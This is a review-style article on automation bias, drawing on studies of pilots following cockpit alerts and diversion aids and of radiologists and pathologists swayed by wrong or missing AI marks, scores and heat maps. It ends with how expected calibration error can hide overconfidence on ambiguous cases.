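# Hazards from machine-learning outputs that a human operator acts on

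## Pilots and automated cockpit advice

Experiments in flight simulators in the 1990s established automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. By then many airliners had "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials and software plans the route, monitors the engines and reports faults. Pilots can usually check a fault warning against other instruments, and Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied whether they do so.

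### The false engine fire

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had glass-cockpit pilots fly scenarios in which they could act on a wrong automated cue (a commission error) or miss a problem because no cue appeared (an omission error). The best-known event was a false engine fire alert, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The pilots were flying a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, when the engine indication and crew alerting system, the display that reports engine faults, announced the fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would also show a real fire.

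Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain their error.

Mosier and colleagues also found that the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared when they described how they had reached their decisions. A pilot can report a cross-check in good faith without having made it, so an interview is weak evidence that the cross-check worked as a barrier (something that can stop an error before it causes harm).

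We cannot tell from the fire trial how many pilots would have shut down an engine without automated advice. Aviation Today reports a separate experiment that comes closer to a comparison, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically.

### What the aid gained and what it cost

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a controlled comparison in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them six times and gave a false instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

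The table gives the average number of correct responses. The figures for the twelve events on which the aid failed are calculated from the reported error counts and totals.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a false prompt from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

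On average the aid helped, and an evaluation that looked only at the bottom row would correctly record an improvement. But students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also obeyed about 65% of its false instructions. Their overall score almost exactly matched the aid's reliability of 88%, which suggests that they added very little as a check on it.

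Too much trust in the aid does not seem to fully explain the students' errors, since they thought it was less reliable than it was. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. A better predictor of error was whether they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Students who felt this way made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

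### Remedies that mostly failed

Airliners have two pilots, and Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first misses. The experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The co-pilot in each pair shared the monitoring while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Having a second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. One possible reason is social loafing, the well-documented tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. A parallel NASA simulation found that the bias persisted in two-pilot crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

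The same experiment varied the training and the display. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, made fewer commission errors, following 2.59 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training. Omission errors did not change.

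The results on accountability are mixed. In the pilot study, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern after the fact, and it may be that careful pilots also feel responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that making students answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, which may be why making them accountable in the experiment added little.

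### An explanation from attention

In an influential 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias and complacency (insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works) as overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one because it rarely needs any. This usually causes no problems, so the habit goes uncorrected. When a decision comes, the operator relies on the automated prompt instead of checking the other instruments. Sometimes the operator looks at an instrument that contradicts the prompt but fails to take in what it shows.

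They read the experiments as showing that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. Automation bias also occurs in teams as well as individuals, and it persists despite training and instructions. Skitka's training result fits this if "persists" means that the bias shrinks without going away.

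If the aid had freed the students' attention from the gauges, they should have tracked the moving target better with it. But their tracking did not improve significantly, and they did not find the work easier. Tracking scores varied a lot between students, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but it is also possible that some of the attention taken off the gauges went to neither task.

None of these aids was a learned model, which works out its own rules from data. Engineers write the rules behind an engine-fire warning, and the experimenters scripted the students' aid. The direction of the effect probably carries over to learned models, because on the attention account an operator's behavior depends mainly on how often the aid has been right and on what else needs doing. The error rates may not carry over. The students could check perfect gauges at a glance, whereas a pilot who doubts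 a learned model's ranking of airports may have no single instrument to check it against and would have to redo part of the analysis. Few airlines, however, would fly with an aid that failed on 12 events in 100.

### Recommendations and continuous support in diversions

A diversion is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination, for example after a technical failure or a medical emergency. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots from four German airlines make three such decisions each in an Airbus A320 simulation, with a decision aid on a tablet. They compared four versions of the aid, with eight pilots on each:

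- The recommendation version appeared once an emergency began and put up to three suggested airports at the top of a table.
- The continuous version ran throughout the flight and marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. It never suggested an airport.
- The combined version ran continuously in normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline version was a plain table of airport data, available only in an emergency.

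The researchers designed one scenario to detect over-reliance. A power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the aid recommends Hanover, the usual alternate. Many other flights bound for Hamburg will also divert there, but the aid does not account for traffic. The pilots knew that the aid considered only the information in the table. Even so, six of the eight pilots with the recommendation version chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did four of eight with the continuous version, three of eight with the combined version and one of eight with the plain table.

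Only the recommendation version differed significantly from the plain table (p = 0.02, one-sided), and the estimate of six times the risk is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 39. The paper does not test the AI versions against each other on this measure. Applying the same test to six of eight against three of eight gives a p-value of about 0.16. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a finished recommendation can narrow what pilots think about, but only weak evidence that continuous support protects against this. Another complication is that pilots who asked what their company preferred were told that Hanover was one of three acceptable airports.

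The continuous version marked slightly wet runways in red at some of the competing airports, including Berlin. The information was accurate, but showing it with too much emphasis pushed pilots towards the worse choice. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many pilots with the AI versions also judged the runways acceptable but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had drawn him towards Hanover.

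In the other two scenarios, nearly everyone chose the same airport with or without AI, so these scenarios provide little evidence about reliance. They do suggest how continuous support can help. In the medical emergency, on a flight over open sea, many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca as their diversion airport before the emergency and used the recommendation to confirm it. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who saw only the recommendation and then had to verify it, although the difference was significant only at a lenient threshold (p = 0.073). The benefit faded when events made the earlier preparation less relevant to the decision. After an engine failure, for instance, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft moved on, and their earlier assessment of the options went out of date.

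Seventeen pilots found the aid's recommendations helpful or wanted them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One critic described the pull to follow a recommendation as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Some pilots suggested that the aid should show its recommendation only after the pilot has decided. One compared this to the way a good captain holds back an opinion so that the first officer's view stays independent.

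This experiment did not test machine learning itself. Zhang and colleagues generated the recommendations with a hand-tuned formula that scored each airport on many criteria, arguing that pilots would find it about as hard to interpret as a neural network. The pilots also flew alone, and all but two were first officers. The researchers describe such comparisons, with experts doing realistic tasks, as rare, partly because professional pilots are expensive and difficult to recruit. There is therefore very little evidence on how crews use machine-learning cockpit aids, and most of what we can say about them is inferred from older automation and from small studies of systems meant to resemble them.

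### European guidance on AI that advises crews

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the proposal is meant to respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to build a framework that other aviation domains can adopt later. Unmanned Airspace, a trade outlet, reported that the proposal covers human factors as well as technical assurance, and that a second one, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each domain. In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft of its latest AI concept paper, with comments due by August 12. These proposals and guidance show what EASA intends to ask for, but they do not yet bind anyone who builds a cockpit aid.

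In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA warned that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI outputs, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants a workable human role that covers training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Applicants should have to answer that with observations of crews, because the pilots in the false-fire trial were wrong about what they would do.

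EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide work between human and machine. Level 1 AI assists a person's information gathering, analysis or decision-making, while Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. All three AI versions of the diversion aid appear to fall under Level 1, because the pilot always made the decision. The level alone does not capture the clearest difference in the Hamburg scenario, which was between a finished recommendation and a plain table of data.

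There could be a similar gap in the scrutiny of AI tools. EASA suggests that AI tools used by approved aviation organizations in their own work may not need formal qualification where people fully and independently verify the outputs. That is reasonable if people actually do the verification. In the false-fire trial, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine even though they had five other indicators they could have used to check for a fire.

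## Mammogram readers and wrong or missing marks

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-ray images of each breast and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, so readers look through many normal images to find a few subtle signs. A reader who doubts the software can usually only re-examine the same image, whereas a pilot who doubts a fire warning can check other instruments.

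Computer-aided detection (CAD) software has marked suspicious regions on mammograms since the late 1990s. The marks point to possible masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer), and the reader decides whether each one matters. Developers intended the marks to prevent oversights and set the software to mark generously. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, found at least one mark on 64% of normal mammograms.

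### How a missing mark came to reassure readers

In a British trial of one such product, the R2 ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they recalled or how many normal cases they cleared. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton of City University London wanted to know how often readers fail when the software has failed. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so they ran a new experiment.

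*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 readers from the trial examined 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked only ten of the cancers correctly, had put marks only in the wrong place on eleven, and had put no marks on nine. The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers then showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

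| Cases | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap was for cancers with no marks. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see, so the researchers asked six experienced readers to look at them again, knowing where each cancer was. They concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Readers recalled 33% of the other 24 with the software and 54% without it, so the gap was smaller but still clear.

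The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software had more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), so lack of expertise probably does not explain its poorer results. Its readers were also somewhat less likely to recall women in general, including those with correctly marked cancers, so part of the gap may reflect general caution about recalls. But such caution would not easily explain why the gap was so much wider for unmarked cancers.

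Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could mislead. A reader might search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or a reader might notice something ambiguous but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. In the second case the reader is using the software to help with diagnosis, which its designers did not intend. There is a hint of this in the original trial, where readers who had been unsure about a normal case without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it. The habit is attractive because on normal cases the reassurance is correct and spares women unnecessary tests.

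Gilbert and colleagues' figures for a later version of the same product help to show how readers could learn this habit. The software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that the original screening had detected, and it left 36% of normal mammograms unmarked. The absence of marks therefore lowers the odds of such a cancer to about a sixth of their previous value, whereas a mark raises them by only about half. But among women whose cancers were found later, at least 45% of the earlier mammograms had no marks, a higher share than among normal cases. Many of those cancers probably left no visible sign at the time. Still, the absence of marks seems to have been good evidence only against the cancers that readers were already finding.

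Gilbert and colleagues took a more favourable view of how readers used the marks. Their readers recalled 82% of cancers with a mark in the right place and 15% of the rest. The researchers argued that missing marks did not mislead readers, because they recalled 29 cancers without a correct mark. These recalls show that readers sometimes relied on their own judgment, but we cannot tell how many of the other 164 cancers they would have recalled without the software. The procedure may also have helped, since these readers had two months of training and wrote down their own findings before they saw any marks. Alberdi's readers were told to look at the films first, but they recorded their findings on printouts that already showed the software's marks.

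### Why the same tool helped some readers and hindered others

The original trial's average result could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that gains and losses cancelled out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data to find out which, in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They defined a cancer's difficulty, *d*, as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and a reader's ability, *s*, as sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) plus specificity (the share of normal cases not recalled) minus one. Recalling women at random scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

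The researchers then used regression to estimate the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*, once with the software and once without. The effect of the software is the difference between the two:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p*<sub>with CAD</sub>(*d*, *s*) − *p*<sub>without CAD</sub>(*d*, *s*)

The software helped the 44 less able readers recall 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more recalls in 1,980 readings. But with the software, the six most able readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer recalls in 90 readings.

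A likely reason is that the software did poorly on the same cancers as the readers. It correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, so it gave little help with the cancers where readers needed it most. Able readers also had more correct recalls to lose. Without the software they recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, and a missing mark can make a reader miss a cancer only if the reader would otherwise have recalled it.

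The finding about the ablest readers is weaker than the interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the estimates, and only six readers fell into the top group. They also selected those six by their scores without the software, which probably included some luck. If the six were no better than the others at difficult cancers, their 40% would have fallen to around 29% on a second reading with or without the software, which would account for most of the drop. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this kind of effect was unlikely to matter much, because ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity (p = 0.08). That p-value is too close to the usual threshold to settle the question. The general point that an average can hide opposite effects does not depend on these six readers.

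*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 2015 study of routine practice that covered 271 US radiologists and more than 300,000 women. The study found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD), and radiologists who used it had lower sensitivity.

### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

Newer mammography software uses deep learning, and some of it grades the mammogram as well as marking regions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the suggested grade is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them grades presented as an AI system's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

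Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Over all 40 mammograms, these rates imply that the inexperienced group was about 62% correct and the very experienced group about 71%, while the suggestions themselves were 70% correct. Like Skitka's students, the readers added little or nothing to the aid's accuracy.

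The experiment probably overstates the problem in practice. The AI was simulated, and few clinics would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have led the radiologists to trust the next 40 too much. The case set contained far more abnormal mammograms than readers see in screening. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, we do not know how the radiologists would have rated the 12 cases with wrong suggestions on their own. Some of those cases may have been harder. In a separate Milan study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

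*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes a 2026 eye-tracking study of ten readers from England's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This was a small pilot study, and everyone read without the AI first, but the result closely resembles what Alberdi and colleagues found with much older software.

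In the eye-tracking data, when the AI had failed to mark a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small next to a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Readers may have looked much less at the cancer itself, which averages over the whole image would hide. If they did not, the data fit better with readers seeing the cancer and deciding that it was harmless.

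### The MASAI screening trial

The best evidence in favour of AI support comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial used the software. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout the reading. Mammograms with scores of 8 to 10 also had marks, which stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end.

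Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and needed 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was about the same.

The trial's final results cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

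ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval result as a 12% reduction, but the trial cannot rule out that there was no reduction at all. The raw numbers are 82 interval cancers against 93. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, so most of the extra cancers were not ones that would have appeared within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, and Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the least aggressive type of in situ cancer, which is some reassurance about overdiagnosis. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure either overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

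MASAI is far stronger evidence than the laboratory studies about whether this way of screening works overall, because it used real patients, a realistic number of cancers and a real AI system. However, its radiologists were mostly experienced, and it tested only one system in one country. The laboratory studies address the narrower question of what happens to women whose cancers the software misses.

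### A better average with a new kind of error

These findings are compatible. Suppose that the software marks a share *q* of all cancers. Readers then recall an additional share *g* of the marked cancers, and they lose a share *l* of the unmarked ones that they would have recalled on their own. The overall change in detection is:

change = *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *l*

The totals in the table below are set to match sensitivity in MASAI, and the drop for unmarked cancers is close to the one in the eye-tracking study. The other figures are invented.

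| Cancers | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that the software marks | 67 | 77 |
| 10 that the software does not mark | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 | 74 | 81 |

Detection rises by seven cancers per 100, but readers miss cancers in three women that they would have found without the software. If the software leaves 10% of cancers unmarked and readers' detection of those falls by 32 percentage points, detection of the marked cancers needs to rise by only about 3.6 points to break even. In Alberdi's experiment, the software had failed on two thirds of the cancers, so the losses outweighed any gains, as would be expected.

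MASAI's main results would look much the same whether or not such losses happened. Interval cancers are a poor measure of them, because many were never visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and judged that 31% were potentially missed, while 69% showed nothing even in retrospect. If the Swedish proportions were similar, only about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were visible at screening. A few extra misses caused by the software would be hard to detect among these, particularly if it also prevented others.

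*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study that included the software version used in MASAI, gives a rough idea of where cancers might be missed. That version gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which suggests how it could help readers find cancers that they now miss. It also gave a lower score to about 13% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under the MASAI rules, one radiologist instead of two would read those mammograms, and seeing the lower score could reassure that radiologist.

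### Which errors become hazardous

A missing mark is most dangerous on a cancer that is visible but ambiguous. If a cancer is invisible on the mammogram, the reader would have missed it anyway. If it is obvious, the reader will probably recall the woman whatever the software shows, as 16 of 20 readers did for one of the unmarked cancers in Alberdi's experiment. Without the software, a reader would often recall a woman with an ambiguous cancer, but with enough doubt that the absence of a mark can change the decision. A hazard analysis (a search for the ways a system could lead to harm) should therefore treat a missing mark as an output, even though nothing appears on the screen.

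If a reader wrongly recalls a healthy woman, further tests will usually reveal the mistake, although she may go through weeks of worry and perhaps a biopsy. A woman whose cancer is missed may not be checked again until she notices symptoms or returns for her next screening, usually 18 months to two years later in Sweden.

Wrong categories are hazardous when they are plausible. A reader can easily reject a suggestion that a clearly normal breast is highly suspicious, but a grade slightly too high or too low is within the range where competent readers disagree. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. These mostly lead to unnecessary tests. Suggestions that are too low are more dangerous because the reader may clear a patient who should be recalled.

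False marks seem to do less direct harm. In the eye-tracking study, readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases that the AI had falsely marked, compared with 21% when they read the same cases without AI. The AI also showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have helped readers dismiss some false marks. But readers can also dismiss correct marks. Watanabe and colleagues, in a study funded by the software's manufacturer, gave seven radiologists 90 mammograms with cancers that had previously been missed. The software raised average detection from 51% to 62%, but the radiologists ignored correct marks on about 17 of the 90 cancers.

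The eye-tracking researchers recommend that manufacturers set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. The simplest way is to lower the threshold for showing a mark, but that would put more marks on normal images. The researchers also warn against increasing the number of marks, because readers in the study took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Unmarked images would also become rarer, and readers might then find them even more reassuring.

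## How the display of certainty changes what readers accept

In the eye-tracking study of English mammogram readers, the AI put three marks on one normal mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with a score of 10%. AuntMinnie reports that six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that image without AI, but only two did with it. The same marks without scores could have worried the readers more, though this is a single case and they had seen it before.

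Software can show the same prediction as a verdict ("fracture"), a percentage, a hedged message ("fracture likely") or a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Language models can add a written explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this format with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Some displays leave out doubt. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software always provides an answer, and a car's software can classify what its sensors have detected with low confidence without the driver knowing. Operators respond to what is on the screen, so a hazard analysis should treat the display as part of the output.

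### Definite and hedged messages

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, varied the wording of a message beside a mammogram while keeping the aid's accuracy the same. They taught 152 non-experts to recognize a cancer and asked each to judge 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. The simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. Participants knew that it would sometimes be wrong but not how often, and they received no feedback during the main task. Each person saw one of four sets of messages:

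| People | Message on flagged images | Message on other images |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants missed more of the cancers that the aid had failed to flag than of those it had flagged. They also raised more false alarms on normal images that it had flagged than on those it had not. The set of messages significantly affected the misses but not the false alarms. The gap between misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was wider with "Present" than with "Likely" (p = 0.003), and wider when every image had a message (p < 0.001). Participants also missed more cancers in total when every image had a message. "Cancer Absent" and a blank space carried the same information in this experiment, but the words probably gave people a stronger reason to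 stop searching.

The group that saw "Cancer Present" and no other messages missed the fewest cancers overall, so the results don't show that hedged wording is safer. The gap between the miss rates for unflagged and flagged cancers can widen because people miss more unflagged cancers or because they find more flagged ones, and only the first is harmful. Hedging may have narrowed the gap by making people miss more flagged cancers. People who saw "Cancer Likely" and no other messages missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

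The study recommends testing definite messages, shown only on suspicious images, in clinics. That seems reasonable, but the evidence is a comparison between four separate groups of non-experts (p = 0.02), none of which worked unaided. The message "Cancer Present" also badly overstated the likelihood of cancer, since only 20 of the 110 flagged images (18%) contained one. Even so, participants must have rejected more than half of the flags, because they reported a cancer on about 50 of the 300 images.

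When people see an aid's marks and what they are told about its accuracy also matter. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the aid's marks. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that people over-relied on the aid less when it was described as less accurate.

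### Heat maps and verdicts on X-rays

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations. They judged each image first without AI help and then with the AI's heat map. Finally, they judged the whole examination after seeing the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. The table gives their accuracy at each stage.

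| Examinations and participants | Before AI | After heat map | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, everyone | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

After all the feedback, participants' accuracy had risen by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fallen by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right only 57% of the time, but it could still help because participants had done worst on the examinations it got right. The mammography software in Povyakalo's reanalysis mostly failed on the same cancers as the readers who used it, so it could correct fewer of their errors.

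More than half of the loss in accuracy on cases the model got wrong came at the heat-map stage, before readers saw the model's verdict. On examinations with an injury or other abnormality, the heat map lowered readers' accuracy from 66% to 58% (p = 0.015), and the verdict then raised it to 72%. A heat map shows which areas influenced the model's verdict, but a reader can easily take a bright area as a sign of disease or a dark one as a sign that nothing is there.

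The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The AI was wrong on only nine examinations, and the researchers found no significant change in accuracy on those. Participants also gave their final answer after seeing every image in the examination, which probably helped them whatever the AI showed. The verdict may therefore have helped accuracy less, and hurt it more, than the table suggests. Many participants used phones or home computers, which may partly explain their low accuracy.

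A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a similar trade-off with chest X-rays. The study compared local explanations, which highlight parts of the image, with global ones, which show similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians with local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

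### How a number pulls an expert's estimate

Seeing a number can shift a reader's judgment partway towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

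The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But clinical decisions often depend on which side of a threshold an estimate falls. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and an overestimate can lead a laboratory to trust a negative result from a sample with too little tumour. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct answer 38 times.

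The researchers divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 estimates include some where the AI was right and some that the expert had already got wrong. On the other hand, experts may have changed some answers simply because they were judging a borderline image a second time.

Rosbach and colleagues estimated the anchoring effect with a regression:

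final estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's own estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

If the AI estimate is 20 points higher, the expert's final estimate is about nine points higher on average. Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts abandoned correct answers 19 times in 280 estimates both with and without time pressure, but their average error in those cases rose from 19 points to 28 under time pressure. That difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases. Experts still moved towards the AI estimate when it was poor, but less strongly.

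A single number can also hide how unstable the estimate is. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, most such models give one figure for a patient's risk with no range, although many are built from datasets too small for precise individual predictions. Showing a range might reduce anchoring, but the pathology experiment did not test this.

### A model can be calibrated and still overconfident where it matters

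A percentage works as a warning only if it is low when the model is likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the outputs it shows at 90% are correct. Suppose that a model shows 90% confidence on every one of 1,000 X-rays:

| X-rays | Confidence shown | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 90% | 760 (95%) | 40 |
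| 200 ambiguous | 90% | 140 (70%) | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 900 (90%) | 100 |

A common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts outputs into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub> / *N*) × |*a*<sub>k</sub> − *c*<sub>k</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of outputs in band *k*, *N* is the total, *a*<sub>k</sub> is the share that are right and *c*<sub>k</sub> is the average confidence. All 1,000 outputs are in the same band, so the error is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. But the model is 20 points overconfident on the ambiguous X-rays, where it makes 60 of its 100 errors. A model that showed 95% on the clear X-rays and 70% on the ambiguous ones would also have an error of 0, but its readers could see which outputs were more likely to be wrong.

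Recalibration may not solve this. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) notes that a common method, temperature scaling, only partly corrects models trained on limited and unbalanced medical data. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidence figures with a single number, so it cannot separate clear cases from ambiguous ones that started with the same score.

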